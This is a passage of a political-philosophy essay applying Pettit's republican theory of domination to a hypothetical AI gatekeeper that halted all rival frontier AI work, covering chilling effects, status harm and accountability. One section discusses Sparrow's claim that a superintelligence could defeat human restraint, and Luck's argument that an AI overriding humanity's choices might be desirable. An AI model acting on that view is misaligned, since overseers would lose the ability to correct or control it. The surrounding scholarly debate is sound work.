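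The test also depends on whose standards determine what counts as a good reason. Pettit says that local standards do, and in 2014 and 2016 he specified the most demanding of them. Without that addition, people could pass the test by getting used to their position, much as Hobbes's prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Haugaard and Pettit observe in a published exchange that people often come to see social structures, including private property, as part of the natural order, which makes them harder to contest. Researchers who had never known a world without the gatekeeper might see it the same way and find it odd to worry about.

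Using the strictest local standards helps as long as somebody nearby still holds strict ones. The meaning of "local" is less clear when one actor has power over researchers everywhere. A tenured professor in a country with strong academic freedom and a scientist at a state institute may have very different ideas about how much dependence is normal. Since both depend on the same gatekeeper, it seems reasonable to use the professor's standards for both.

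Finally, people often defer to someone because they want something from them. Pettit holds that wanting another person's affection or patronage can be a good reason for deference without being a sign of domination, because it doesn't come from that person's power to interfere. A niece who flatters her rich aunt therefore passes the eyeball test. If the aunt leaves her money elsewhere, the niece will be no worse off than if the aunt had never existed.

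A researcher who praises the gatekeeper's safety reports in the hope of a job there is in a different position from the niece, although the test at first seems to excuse a good deal of such flattery. Unlike the aunt, the gatekeeper has closed down the other places where the researcher might have done the same work. If five organisations were building frontier systems, flattering one of them would be ordinary careerism. If only one is left because it stopped the other four, its power to interfere helps to explain why its patronage is worth so much.

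### Which choices, and how much protection

Pettit uses the test to settle both which choices a society must protect (*breadth*) and how secure people must be in making them (*depth*).

To count as a basic liberty, a choice must be one that everyone can exercise at the same time. Taking whatever you like is not a basic liberty, because two people can't both take the same bicycle. People must also be able to enjoy the choice when many others are making it. Addressing an audience whenever you wish fails this condition, because people get little out of speaking while everyone else is speaking. Laws and conventions can often turn an unsuitable choice into a suitable one. For example, everyone can have the liberty to drive if the rules of the road stop people from driving on whichever side they like.

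The list of basic liberties should not leave out any choice that everyone could exercise together, because some people would then be able to dominate others in that choice. But the list need only include general liberties, which Pettit calls "upstream". Someone with the liberty to communicate what they think doesn't need a separate liberty to complain about chip allocations. Pettit expects the list to include thought, religion, speech, association, movement, ownership and trade under accepted rules, and changing one's occupation. He also expects it to vary with technology, because people need different liberties to function in different societies.

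The eyeball test is slightly circular, since it helps to select the liberties and is then used to judge whether people are secure in them. This does little harm for speech and religion, which almost everyone agrees belong on the list, but it is more of a problem for a new activity such as training AI models, about which few people have settled intuitions.

Pettit doesn't require protection so deep that it insulates people completely from others. Nobody needs protection against trivial penalties. A researcher would have no good reason to fear a gatekeeper that could at most delay an application by a day, but would have good reason to fear one that could end their access for good. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which make people immune to a disease whether or not they know it. Likewise, a researcher with strong legal protection would pass the test even before learning of that protection,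 though they might keep censoring themselves until they did.

### Is the test too vague?

Bögner, Elgert and Iselt (2015) call the eyeball test "a problematic testing device" in the subtitle of *Focusing on the Eyeball Test*. Johnson calls it "hopelessly subjective" in his review. He thinks, for example, that he could look the investor Warren Buffett in the eye and feel like an equal, although Buffett had 58 billion dollars and Johnson expected never to have one million.

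The charge of subjectivity seems mistaken, since the result depends on whether Buffett could use his money to interfere with Johnson's basic liberties and get away with it, not on how Johnson feels about him. But Johnson also says that such a large gap in wealth would seem unfair even if the law gave Buffett no power over him. Pettit can accept that some inequalities pass the test, and he says that free people may differ in whether they can afford a private plane. Anyone who thinks such gaps are unjust will need another principle to explain why.

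The same goes for AI. Suppose the gatekeeper became enormously rich from its systems but had no power over anyone else's work. People might reasonably demand a share of the money, but the eyeball test would not support their demand.

Southwood doubts that the test leads to Pettit's conclusions, for three reasons. First, he questions whether a minimum level of protection is what people need to look each other in the eye. If everyone is above the minimum but rich white men in positions of economic power are far above it, the others may still feel some strain. And if everyone is far below it to a similar degree, with some people dominated at work and others at home, they may still be able to look each other in the eye.

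Pettit can answer the second case by pointing out that protection must be adequate as well as equal. An employee at the mercy of an employer has good reason to fear the employer, even if the employer is at the mercy of somebody else. The case is more awkward if two people dominate each other, as when the owners of two AI companies could each ruin the other at will. There is no imbalance of power between them, so they seem to pass by the 2024 wording. They fail by the 2026 wording, under which all that matters is whether the other's power gives good reason for fear. The newer wording gives the more sensible result, because the two owners are hardly secure.

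Southwood next objects that the test might really be about psychological evils such as humiliation, which don't always accompany domination. Members of a despised minority may feel worthless despite full legal protection, and people under domination may have a robust sense of their own worth. These are the timid and defiant cases again, and the phrase "good reason" handles both. But the phrase also turns a vivid image into something close to a restatement of the definition of domination, so the test gives little independent support for the idea that unused power makes people unfree.

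His last objection is that the test may support contractualism as much as republicanism. Contractualism is a family of theories that includes the view that laws are just if no citizen could reasonably object to them. The choice between the theories would matter under a gatekeeper. If an exceptionally wise gatekeeper issued rules whose content nobody could reasonably reject, some contractualists might have little to complain about, but Pettit would still object that nobody could hold the gatekeeper to those rules.

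Southwood suggests that Pettit could reply that he wants a theory governments can use in everyday decisions, and that a rival theory might satisfy the test better on paper but be less useful as a guide. This reply is reasonable but limited. It also suggests a modest view of the test, as a rule of thumb for applying a theory accepted on other grounds.

### Is building frontier AI a basic liberty?

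The gatekeeper's most dramatic act was to halt everyone else's frontier development. Whether that violated anyone's basic liberties depends on whether training the most capable AI systems is a choice everyone could make at the same time.

There aren't enough chips in the world for everyone to train AI models, but that doesn't settle whether doing so is a basic liberty. There isn't enough fuel for everyone to fly by private plane either, and Pettit still counts freedom of movement as one. The liberty at issue would have to be something like training whatever model you can afford, under rules that apply to everyone.

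Danger is a better reason to deny that frontier training is a basic liberty. Suppose that each frontier project independently has a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe. A single project might look tolerable, but ten would raise the chance of a catastrophe to about 10%, and a hundred to about 63%. If everyone with the means exercised this liberty, everyone would probably soon lose it, along with every other liberty. Pettit (2026) requires basic liberties to be compatible with each other, so that one person's exercise of a liberty leaves room for everyone else to exercise all the rest.

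Pettit applies similar reasoning to states in *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), where he argues that the liberties of a sovereign people don't include one-sided contributions to global harms such as climate change or antibiotic resistance. Frontier training belongs in that category if it is as dangerous as the gatekeeper believes.

This argument depends on the size of the risk, which experts dispute. If the risk turned out to be negligible, the ban would be an unnecessary restriction of the kind Pettit rules out. He also leaves each society to identify its basic liberties through its own laws and norms, which gives the gatekeeper no special authority to decide them for everyone.

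Driving under the rules of the road may be part of a basic liberty, even though dangerous driving is not. Similarly, if some safety rules would let many groups train frontier models without much danger, people might have a claim to train them under those rules. The argument from danger therefore supports a total ban only if no such rules would work. A supporter of the ban might say that one mistake would be enough to kill everyone, and that no inspectorate is reliable enough to prevent every mistake.

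Even a justified ban on frontier training would not give the gatekeeper a right to continue alone. A basic liberty must be one that everyone can exercise at once, so training reserved for one actor doesn't qualify. The gatekeeper therefore needs some other justification for its own work. It might argue that the world is safer with one careful project than with none. That may be true, but it is an argument for giving someone a public office, and officeholders are normally accountable to others.

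Hardly anyone needs to train a frontier model to function in society. But in the small state that has begun to run its public services on AI, a person who loses access to AI models may soon be unable to claim a benefit or do their job. By Pettit's standard, ordinary use of AI could become a basic liberty there, much as access to roads did elsewhere.

### The same levers control harmless work

Suppose, then, that the ban on frontier training takes away nothing that people had a right to. The gatekeeper enforces it by controlling chips, access to models, licences and inspections, and these controls affect more than frontier training. A researcher who loses access to chips can't run harmless experiments any more than dangerous ones, and may be unable to check the gatekeeper's claims about its own systems. A company that loses its licence can no longer trade. The power to enforce a reasonable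 ban is therefore also a power over speech, research and trade, which are all on or close to Pettit's list.

In his 2026 paper, Pettit describes a team of lifesavers hired by a local council to watch a beach. Their job is legitimate, and rescuing a swimmer from a rip current doesn't reduce anyone's freedom much. But if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate everyone on the beach. Someone who had insulted a lifesaver in the pub would hesitate to go into the water. The problem is that the lifesavers would have more power than their purpose requires, and the gatekeeper has a similar excess of power.

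That gap could be narrower. For example, the gatekeeper might sell chips that can't take part in training runs above a certain size but work normally otherwise, and then give up any means of turning them off. Researchers couldn't train a frontier model, but they would have little to fear from publishing a paper. This would be hard to build because researchers may find ways to train stronger models with less computing power, and the gatekeeper would then want to lower the limit. Anyone who could lower it at will would regain much of the old power. Still, the example shows that people can consistently support a strict ban on dangerous training and object to the gatekeeper.

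### When the ruler is the problem

Pettit designed the eyeball test for relations among citizens. A government can use it to work out which laws its people need to be safe from one another, including from companies and churches. But a government strong enough to provide that protection is also strong enough to dominate everybody, and Pettit has a different test for that danger.

Every government makes decisions that some people dislike, such as building a prison near their homes. A political system passes the *tough-luck test* if it gives those people good reason to think that the decision was just tough luck, and not the product of a will that was hostile or indifferent to them. Pettit thinks they will have such reason if they share equally with everyone else in controlling the government. The system can pass even if some officials were hostile, provided that its proper operation would have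 led to the prison anyway.

A system passes the eyeball test only if its citizens together deny the state the power to keep people within its borders by force, single out individuals for worse treatment, or choose whatever laws it likes for everybody.

In his 2016 paper, Pettit uses the example of a benevolent colonial government to show why both tests are necessary. The government makes good laws and protects its subjects from each other, so they can look one another in the eye. But nothing forces it to keep doing this, and the subjects have no control over it. They have what Pettit calls private non-domination but are still subject to public domination.

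The global gatekeeper is more like this colonial government than a bullying employer. It might even improve relations among the people who depend on it. If it gave every university the same computing time, for instance, the researcher would no longer need to humour a large company to get some, and could look every colleague and company director in the eye. The gatekeeper might reasonably be proud of this, but it would still decide everyone's allocation as it saw fit.

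The tough-luck test therefore seems right for the gatekeeper's decisions about who may do what, even if the gatekeeper is legally a private company, because it makes rules for everybody and is under no higher authority. The researcher would also fail the eyeball test, having good reason to fear the gatekeeper, but that test would point to a less useful remedy. The state can pass an employment law when an employer dominates its staff, but nobody can pass a law over a global gatekeeper unless the people subject to it first gain some control over it.

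The gatekeeper does badly on the tough-luck test. Nobody can escape its jurisdiction. Pettit excuses states for being inescapable because no agent set up the system of states, but the gatekeeper made itself inescapable by halting its rivals. It can also treat similar researchers differently and change its rules at will.

Suppose 100 researchers apply for computing time and there is enough for 60. If the gatekeeper had to use published criteria, and an independent panel could overturn its decisions, those who missed out could put it down to a strong field. As things are, a researcher who criticised the gatekeeper in March and is refused in May can't tell whether the refusal was tough luck or retaliation. Even if the gatekeeper was fair, it can't easily show this, and the researcher has no good reason to assume it.

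Putting people in control of the gatekeeper might create another master. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, makes this objection to Pettit's theory in general. If the people have enough power to resist their government, Simpson argues, they must also have enough power to dominate any individual.

Pettit replies that this confuses two kinds of group. Some groups can form new plans to suit new circumstances, as a town council does, while others can act together only on plans they already have. Drivers together prevent collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no plan for attacking cyclists together and so, as a group, no power to do it. He thinks a people under a constitution is a group of the second kind. It has established procedures for electing representatives and for challenging the government, but none for picking on one citizen.

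This reply is fairly convincing for voters, but it would not cover every way of controlling an AI gatekeeper. The most likely arrangement might be a council of powerful states that reviewed the gatekeeper's decisions, and such a council could form new plans, such as cutting off a small country that had annoyed its members. To meet Simpson's objection, the council's powers would have to be narrow. For example, it might be able to overturn refusals and dismiss the gatekeeper's directors, but not to order anyone's disconnection.

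### Can a company or a state take the test?

Two of the three dependents in the scenario are not people. It is unclear whether the eyeball test applies to a company at all, because a company can't be afraid and has no feelings about its public statements, although they may be deferential.

Pettit holds that the domination of a collective matters only for its effect on individuals, and in 2016 he wrote that he saw nothing bad in the domination of a corporate body in itself. The natural way to apply the test is therefore to ask, for each person connected with the organisation, whether the gatekeeper's power over it gives that person good reason to be fearful or deferential when exercising their own basic liberties.

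The eyeball test gives different answers for different people in the same company. A founder who has put everything into the company can't safely criticise the gatekeeper, even in a private capacity, because the gatekeeper could respond by cutting off the company's models. An engineer who would lose their job if that happened is also exposed, though less so if they could work for an employer that doesn't need the gatekeeper's goodwill. An investor with tiny shares in this company and a thousand others has very little to fear. Saying only that the gatekeeper dominates the company would hide these differences.

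Focusing on individuals also avoids giving the company's freedom too much weight. The company may have power over its staff and customers. If dominating a company were wrong in itself, a rule that stopped it from mistreating its workers could count as a loss of freedom to weigh against the workers' gain. On Pettit's view, the company's independence matters only for what it does for people, so the workers' claim comes first.

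A state has a stronger claim than a company, because citizens are supposed to control it. Pettit argued in 2016 that people are free from domination by their own state only if they control what it does, and that they don't fully control it if an outside power can block some of its laws or policies. The outsider's power then reaches them through their own government, so they are not fully free even if the constitution is perfect. In the small state, voters might each cast an equal vote and elect a government that had promised to tax the gatekeeper, but the decision would not really be theirs if the government then dropped the idea for fear of losing chips.

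This argument protects states only to the extent that citizens control them. If the small state were a dictatorship, the gatekeeper's hold over the dictator would not take any control away from the citizens, since they had none. They might still suffer if the chips stopped coming. (Pettit has a separate "straight talk" test for dealings between peoples.)

### The researcher's result

The eyeball test applies directly to a university researcher as an individual. Training a frontier model was probably never one of the researcher's basic liberties, and they could not have afforded it anyway. Publishing criticism, choosing research topics and continuing in their occupation are much closer to the liberties on Pettit's list. The gatekeeper can interfere with all of these by withdrawing computing time or access to models, and if it turned against the researcher, no court or rival supplier would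 stand in its way. The researcher therefore has good reason to fear the gatekeeper and defer to it, and so fails the test.

They would fail the test even if they had published every criticism they had and the gatekeeper had always been polite. They would also fail if they supported the ban on frontier training and thought the gatekeeper the best available organisation to enforce it, because a person can welcome the gatekeeper and still have reason to be nervous about displeasing it.

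Another promise from the gatekeeper would not change the researcher's result on the eyeball test. A second supplier would help a great deal if the researcher could move their experiments there in a week, but much less if they had to start again. A right of appeal to an independent body that could restore access would probably be enough for the researcher to pass, even with the ban still in force, as long as appeals were quick enough to help someone on a two-year grant.

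The gatekeeper's power may also disturb the researcher's relations with colleagues. Suppose a rival at another university has a friend at the gatekeeper and could mention over dinner that the researcher's experiments look reckless. The rival has no legal power over the researcher. But if that remark could lead the gatekeeper to cut off the researcher's access without a hearing, the researcher has good reason to be careful in reviewing the rival's next paper. A benevolent colonial government could prevent this by ignoring gossip. If it sometimes listened, its subjects would have reason to fear anyone who could influence it, and they could no longer be sure of passing the eyeball test even among themselves.

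## Lower status without interference or fear

Pettit's claim about standing can be true even if no one stays silent, flatters or comes to feel inferior, so the fairest test of it is a case in which nothing happens.

Suppose the gatekeeper has never interfered with anyone. Its rivals gave up frontier work of their own accord. It has the same unchecked power as before, but its directors find the idea of using it repellent and never will. The dependents aren't afraid. The researcher publishes every criticism, the company complains about the inspection rule, and the small state votes as it likes. If they are harmed at all, it must be by a *status harm*, a loss of equal standing caused by domination itself rather than by interference or fear.

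The republican case for such a harm has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The gatekeeper can interfere at will with the dependents' basic liberties.
2. People whose basic liberties are open to interference at will exercise them only by permission.
3. People who exercise their basic liberties only by permission have lower standing than free persons.
4. Lower standing of this kind is bad for people, whether or not they notice it.
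5. So the dependents suffer a harm, although nobody has interfered with them or frightened them.

The premise that the gatekeeper *can* interfere seems safe. Its directors would never cut anyone off, but they know where the switch is and it works, so they are able to interfere, just as a lifelong vegetarian is able to eat a steak. If the chips had no off switch and the directors had no other way to interfere, the argument would fail at this premise. The other premises are more controversial.

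### Domination that nobody notices

Skinner's account does little to support this argument, because he ties unfreedom to awareness of dependence and concedes that a ruler known to be harmless constrains nobody. Only Pettit, who does not require such awareness, can call these dependents unfree.

The philosopher Gerald Gaus (2003) thought this made Pettit's view absurd. He imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who spent the 1990s secretly maintaining a battery of nuclear missiles as a hobby. Gaus granted that he himself would have been a little less secure than he believed. But he found it incredible that his freedom would have increased on the day the general gave the missiles away, since he had never heard of the man.

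Some republicans avoid this result by holding that domination requires a social relationship, in which people take each other's likely reactions into account. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* rejects this view because a person can be dependent on someone without knowing it, and accepts that the general made people less free. The paper treats such cases as evidence of gaps in regulation. A private individual can hold missiles only if weapons controls are lax and no international body tracks old warheads, and republicans already have reason to want those gaps closed.

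The AI equivalent would be a chip maker that had secretly built an off switch into every processor it sold. If a journalist found the switch, people reading the story would say that they *had been* at the company's mercy for years. So domination doesn't seem to require a social relationship. If it did, the company would have dominated nobody until the story came out, and would then have started dominating everyone who relied on its chips without having done anything new.

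So people can probably be dominated without knowing it, but it is less clear that this is bad for them. The readers may be alarmed mostly by the thought of what the company might have done, but in the test case the gatekeeper was never going to do anything.

### Is the probability of interference enough?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have developed in detail the objection that the view of freedom as non-interference already accounts for whatever is bad about domination. Carter maintains that a careful version of this view gives practically the same answers as the republican view to questions such as who is freer than whom.

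*Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci, 2023) explains that their measure counts the *combinations* of actions a person could perform, and weights future ones by the probability that nobody will prevent them. A highwayman who demands your money or your life leaves you free to keep either, but not both.

The researcher's freedom depends on being able to criticise the gatekeeper this year and still have computing time next year. If a vindictive gatekeeper would cut off four critics in five, the chance of having both is 20%. Under a mild one it might be 99%. The measure also explains why flattery doesn't make people free. A flatterer may be sure of keeping their access, but they still can't count on keeping it if they criticise the gatekeeper.

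In the test case, however, the chance is 100%, the same as it would be without a gatekeeper. Carter and Kramer accept that the dependents have then lost no freedom. In *Freedom and the Rule of Law* (2010), Kramer describes a person who is strong enough to exploit everyone nearby but too shy and reclusive ever to do so. The neighbours don't have to adjust their conduct to this person's wishes, and Kramer thinks calling them severely unfree distorts the situation. In an earlier version, the recluse is a gentle giant who moves to far-off hills to avoid meeting the villagers.

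Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson reach a similar view in "Freedom from Fear" (2007). Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, quotes their opening example, a city ordinance against painting houses white. The ordinance affects the owners' freedom long before a constable knocks on the door, so freedom can't just be the absence of actual interference. But there is always some chance that a constable will turn up, and it would be premature to fear that chance alone. Goodin and Jackson conclude that freedom is the absence of "any probable external impediments to action". On their view, a gatekeeper that is certain never to act does not reduce anyone's freedom.

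Pettit replied in "Freedom and Probability" (2008) that republicans should consider the odds when a power might emerge, but not when an agent already has it.

His 2026 paper contrasts what is possible *for* an existing agent with the possibility *that* such an agent will come about. Suppose a start-up might, with a lot of luck, corner the world's chip supply in ten years. The researcher has reason to worry in proportion to the odds, but the start-up does not dominate anyone today. The gatekeeper with its working switch does dominate the researcher, because it can already cut the researcher off.

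Pettit's distinction answers the charge that republicans fear every imaginable world. The gatekeeper's power exists in the actual world, just as an unbroken glass is already fragile. But Carter and Kramer can agree that the power is real and still ask why it matters if it will certainly stay unused. The distinction identifies where domination exists without showing that it is always bad.

An example by de Bruin, which Boccacci discusses, isolates the disagreement. Tania stands in front of the lift that Sue needs to reach her flat. No law restrains Tania and she is strong enough to keep Sue out, but she steps aside every time. In another world there is no Tania. Sue gets home equally reliably in both worlds. Most people would probably prefer the world without Tania. But it is hard to picture her there every evening without wondering whether she will step aside tomorrow, so the preference is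 weak evidence about a case in which there is no doubt that she will.

Goldwater defends non-interference differently, arguing that a slave's master is always interfering, just as a prison wall interferes even with a prisoner who sits quietly in the middle of the cell. This works for a master who would punish disobedience, but not for the reclusive gatekeeper, because a dependent who disobeyed or tried to leave would meet no resistance.

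The probability view has its own problem, because Carter and Kramer's measure could rank a slave as freer than the same person after being freed. Boccacci cites Harbour's argument that a slave with a rich, indulgent master might have more options than they would if freed into destitution. Likewise, a gatekeeper that gave everyone free computing time might leave the university researcher freer than an open market in which they could afford none. Boccacci responds that domination can lower the *value* of people's freedom even where it doesn't reduce the amount.

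That seems a sensible way to describe the researcher with free computing time, who can do a great deal but only with someone else's permission. It would not persuade Kramer that the giant's villagers are missing anything. The premise about permission therefore holds as a description, since the dependents have their options only because the gatekeeper allows them. Measuring options cannot settle whether this is bad in itself when the permission is certain to continue, because that question is about the value of standing.

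### Would domination be everywhere?

If unused power is enough for domination, a gatekeeper may be only one of millions of masters. Simpson's objection to popular control of government is part of this broader challenge. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) illustrates it with a visit to a café. The other customers could band together and throw you out, and on Simpson's account only their decency stops them. Republicans say that a master's decency doesn't make a slave free, so it seems that the customers dominate you. Everyone would then have the same low standing, and there would be no reason to single out the gatekeeper for complaint.

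Lovett and Pettit reply that people who could overpower someone by acting together are not able to do so until they can coordinate. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could successfully attack her, though no single neighbour could. Even if two of them want to, they can't act as a team unless both know that they share this wish and both know of a plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society they would find it risky even to ask each other.

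Some groups do meet these conditions without ever having acted. Lovett and Pettit's example is a Black customer entering a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century. Everyone present knows that if one of the white people tells the newcomer to leave, the rest will back that person up, so the group dominates the newcomer even if nobody says anything.

The reply answers Simpson's café example, and it also shows that several organisations can together be a gatekeeper. Suppose three companies each control one stage of chip production, and any two could cut off a customer by acting together. If they have never discussed doing so, they are like the jogger's neighbours, but they are effectively a gatekeeper once they have a joint committee for refusing customers and each knows that the others will honour the committee's decisions.

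However, these cases may differ very little, since two of the companies might need only one telephone call to form a plan. Lovett and Pettit accept that people could then have good reason for fear, but they attribute it to the probability that the companies will gain the power to interfere, not to domination. Their position is consistent, but it makes a large difference in status depend on whether somebody has made the call. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, concludes that republican freedom might be possible, though the protection it requires is too vague for a definite verdict.

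This uncertainty doesn't apply to the global gatekeeper. It is an existing organisation with staff, procedures and a switch, so it doesn't have to find partners or agree on a plan.

### Inferior to whom?

Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with having a master. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), which Pettit's 2026 paper quotes at length, Kolodny argues that the real complaint is about being inferior to other people. One person may rank below another because the other has power over them, has more power over third parties, or gets more respect for no good reason. Kolodny objects to such rankings only when nothing "tempers" them. A difference in power matters less if it is brief, limited to a few contexts or easy to escape.

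On Kolodny's view, power over someone makes them inferior only if the stronger person uses it or welcomes having it, or the weaker person submits to it. The reclusive gatekeeper's directors neither use their power nor welcome it, so their dependents are inferior only if they submit. The dependents aren't afraid, but Kolodny also counts gratitude as submission. A researcher who felt thankful to be left alone would therefore rank below the directors, while a colleague who took it for granted would not.

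Kolodny also holds that nobody can rank below the gatekeeper itself, because ranks compare individual human beings. He calls it a kind of category mistake to treat a person as inferior to a collective body. But a collective acts through people. He writes that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", and citizens can object to ranking below them. The researcher's complaint would therefore be about ranking below the directors, or below the official who allocates computing time.

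Kolodny thinks officials can avoid being anyone's superior if their power serves impersonal reasons, their decisions apply to them too, and they answer to the people affected, who have equal opportunities to influence them. He leaves open whether equal influence is necessary.

Pettit agrees that individuals can't rank below a collective, but he denies that this removes the problem. Collectives can make and carry out decisions, so they can have people in their power whatever anyone's rank. He also rejects Kolodny's claim that words like "mastery" and "servitude" are mainly about rank. A master is someone with power over others, and their low rank usually follows once everybody knows about that power. He adds that slavery and caste are wrong in too many ways to show whether the complaint about power or the one about rank is the basic one.

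Pettit's strongest reply is that if inferiority depends on attitudes, a change of attitude can end it. He uses the marriage in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom put Nora in her husband Torvald's power. On Kolodny's view, Nora would no longer be subordinate if Torvald had only goodwill towards her and regretted his position. The weaker party could also end the subordination by becoming indifferent or defiant, and might then be to blame for failing to. Applied to AI, this would mean telling frightened researchers to overcome their fear. And if the gatekeeper's officials could meet Kolodny's conditions just by choosing to, they could stop meeting them at any time.

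Kolodny seems right about part of what people mind. An allocation official who enjoys hearing visitors lower their voices does them a wrong that a modest official with the same powers does not. But Kolodny's account leaves the dependents with no complaint in the test case, provided that nobody is smug or grateful. Republicans who want to keep the status argument must therefore use "standing" to mean the secure position of a free person rather than social rank. The dependents lack that position whatever anyone feels about it. This makes the premise about lower standing true almost by definition, and the argument then depends even more on the claim that lacking such a position is bad for people.

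### Pets, gods and children

Kolodny restricts his account to relations between human beings, so if the gatekeeper were an AI system with no officials behind it, nobody would rank below it in his sense. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued on republican grounds that such a system would still be humanity's master.

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970 about computers taking control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms humans at almost everything) hope to make it "friendly", so that it cares about human welfare. Sparrow replies that humans under a friendly superintelligence would still be like pets, however kindly it treated them.

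He considers a friendly AI that would act only after asking people what they want. Asking would not be enough, because power is compatible with liberty only if its holder both has to justify itself to people and can be stopped by them when they remain unconvinced. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but people who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to restrain it.

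A guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone doesn't satisfy Sparrow either, because the AI could still do harm if it wanted to. He would accept a design that made harmful desires impossible, but he doubts anyone could impose one on a superintelligence. Making its motives unchangeable would also make any mistake about what people's interests are permanent.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers that this argument proves too much. God, as many philosophers conceive of him, is at least as powerful as a superintelligence, and no human could overthrow him. His goodness would not help, because Sparrow has ruled out benevolence as a protection. The argument therefore implies that people should hope God doesn't exist, so anyone who would welcome his existence has to reject one of its premises.

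Luck denies that people should want to be free without qualification, and compares two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps humanity become rich and decadent, and humans decide to wipe out every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. The aliens die in the future where the AI can't act against human interests, but in the other the AI can, and it stops the attack. The second future is better even though its AI dominates humanity, so Luck concludes that people should want *optimal* freedom, which is as much as they can have while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when it is right to do so. Parents similarly have power over their children that no ordinary adult should have over another.

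The example of the aliens supports less than Luck needs, because an AI with only the power to prevent mass killing would also have saved them. Luck could reply that nobody can list every future atrocity in advance, which is a fair argument for some discretion but not for unlimited discretion. The comparison with God also assumes an answer to the hardest practical question, since God is perfectly good by definition and an AI is not.

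Sparrow and Luck agree more than their titles suggest. Sparrow allows that people might in some circumstances have reason to agree to become an AI's pets, as long as they recognise this as a threat and not a promise. Luck isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have such power. Neither shows that the loss of freedom is imaginary. They disagree about whether people should mind it when the master is good enough, and the reclusive gatekeeper raises the same question.

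### When the gatekeeper is human

A gatekeeper run by people is easier to restrain than Sparrow's superintelligence. Its directors are no cleverer than everybody else, and they need factories, electricity and staff who might refuse an order. Sparrow can say that no check on a superintelligence would work, but people could impose checks on a human organisation that lacks them, even if with great difficulty.

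Human directors also retire and die, so nobody could be certain that the gatekeeper would stay harmless. Suppose the present director would never abuse the position, but each successor has a 5% chance of being someone who would. With a new director every five years, there is about a 40% chance of at least one such person in the next fifty years. The probability of interference is then no longer zero, so Carter and Kramer would agree with Pettit that the dependents are less free. They disagree about the case where that probability is zero, which could hardly arise with a human gatekeeper.

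Kolodny's complaint also applies again, because the directors are people and can outrank other people. Luck's comparisons become much weaker. Parents know more than small children about almost everything, and the children grow up. The directors would be adults ruling other adults, some of whom would understand AI better than the directors did, and the arrangement would have no natural end.

A human gatekeeper is worse than a friendly superintelligence in one respect. Being weaker than something that exceeds every human being is little insult, but a researcher who needs a former classmate's permission has more to resent.

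### Weighing standing against catastrophe

Even if domination imposes a status harm, the benefit of a gatekeeper that prevents a catastrophe could easily outweigh it. Pettit himself says only that the domination of a choice may always be bad *pro tanto*, meaning bad as far as it goes.

For a rough comparison, suppose that the gatekeeper reduces the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone from 10% to 5%, and that the status harm removes a fraction *s* of the value of each dependent's life. People are better off with the gatekeeper if 0.95 × (1 − *s*) is greater than 0.90, that is, if *s* is below about 5.3%. Many people would put the harm of a gatekeeper that never bothers them well below that, and some would put it at zero.

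The comparison changes if there is a safer alternative to having no gatekeeper. Suppose a body with the same powers, but answerable to an independent court, would be slightly slower and reduce the risk only to 5.5%. If this accountable body imposed no status harm, the unchecked gatekeeper would be the better choice only if *s* were below about 0.5%. Most of the benefit comes from controlling dangerous AI work, not from the lack of accountability, so preventing catastrophe justifies the power to refuse much more easily than leaving that power unchecked.

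The arrangement's duration also matters. If it ended after twenty years and humanity survived for thousands, even a serious status harm would be small compared with the gain. Permanent domination would affect every later generation and leave the threshold unchanged. A gatekeeper that credibly promised to give up its power would therefore have a stronger case, but such a promise is hard to believe from an actor that nobody can remove.

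Some republicans would object to the whole calculation. Lovett and Pettit note that most republicans value non-domination for what it does for people's well-being, while Kantians such as Rainer Forst base it on duty. If people have a right not to live at another's mercy, violating that right isn't simply one harm to weigh against others. But few defenders of rights think that rights hold even if everyone will die as a result, and dead people have no standing to protect. The Kantian view mainly raises the burden of proof, so the gatekeeper would need good evidence of the danger and of the lack of alternatives, not merely its own favourable estimate.

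Even if the status harm were justified, the dependents would still have claims against the gatekeeper. Luck cites Anca Gheaus's view that parents should raise children in the least dominating way they can. Similarly, a gatekeeper should keep only as much unchecked power as it needs to prevent the catastrophe. If an independent court could review its refusals without making the world less safe, the gatekeeper would wrong its dependents by rejecting the court, even if it had saved their lives.

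## Chilling effects: definition, causes and evidence

Dependents could lose standing even if they all spoke freely. Whether they would speak freely is a separate, empirical question. Most of the evidence on it concerns the *chilling effect*, in which fear of a penalty, surveillance or loss of favour deters people from permitted speech or conduct.

The metaphor comes from American judges in the early Cold War. In 1952 Justice Felix Frankfurter objected to a loyalty oath that Oklahoma required of its public employees, including teachers, because it tended to "chill that free play of the spirit" which teachers should cultivate. Teachers who could lose their jobs for having once belonged to a disapproved organization had good reason to avoid joining any, even though the oath didn't forbid anyone to discuss politics.

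### Deterrence by mistake

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer turned the metaphor into a theory in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). He starts from the fact that courts sometimes punish people who did nothing wrong, because laws are vague and evidence is patchy. People who want to obey the law know this, so some give up lawful conduct that is close to what the law forbids. A newspaper may drop a true story about a corrupt minister because the editor isn't sure the paper could prove it in court.

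Penalties are supposed to deter unlawful conduct, and Schauer calls that effect benign. But the same penalties also deter some lawful conduct. Since no legal system can avoid every mistake, lawmakers have to decide which mistakes they would rather make, and he thinks they should prefer to leave some harmful speech unpunished.

The theory needs adjusting before it fits a global AI gatekeeper. When a court convicts an innocent editor, it has misapplied a rule, and a higher court can rule that it did. A gatekeeper that interferes at will is not bound by any rule that it could misapply. The closest equivalent to permitted work is work covered by the gatekeeper's promise to leave everything except frontier development alone, and the closest equivalent to a mistake is treating that work as frontier development.

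### A permitted project that nobody starts

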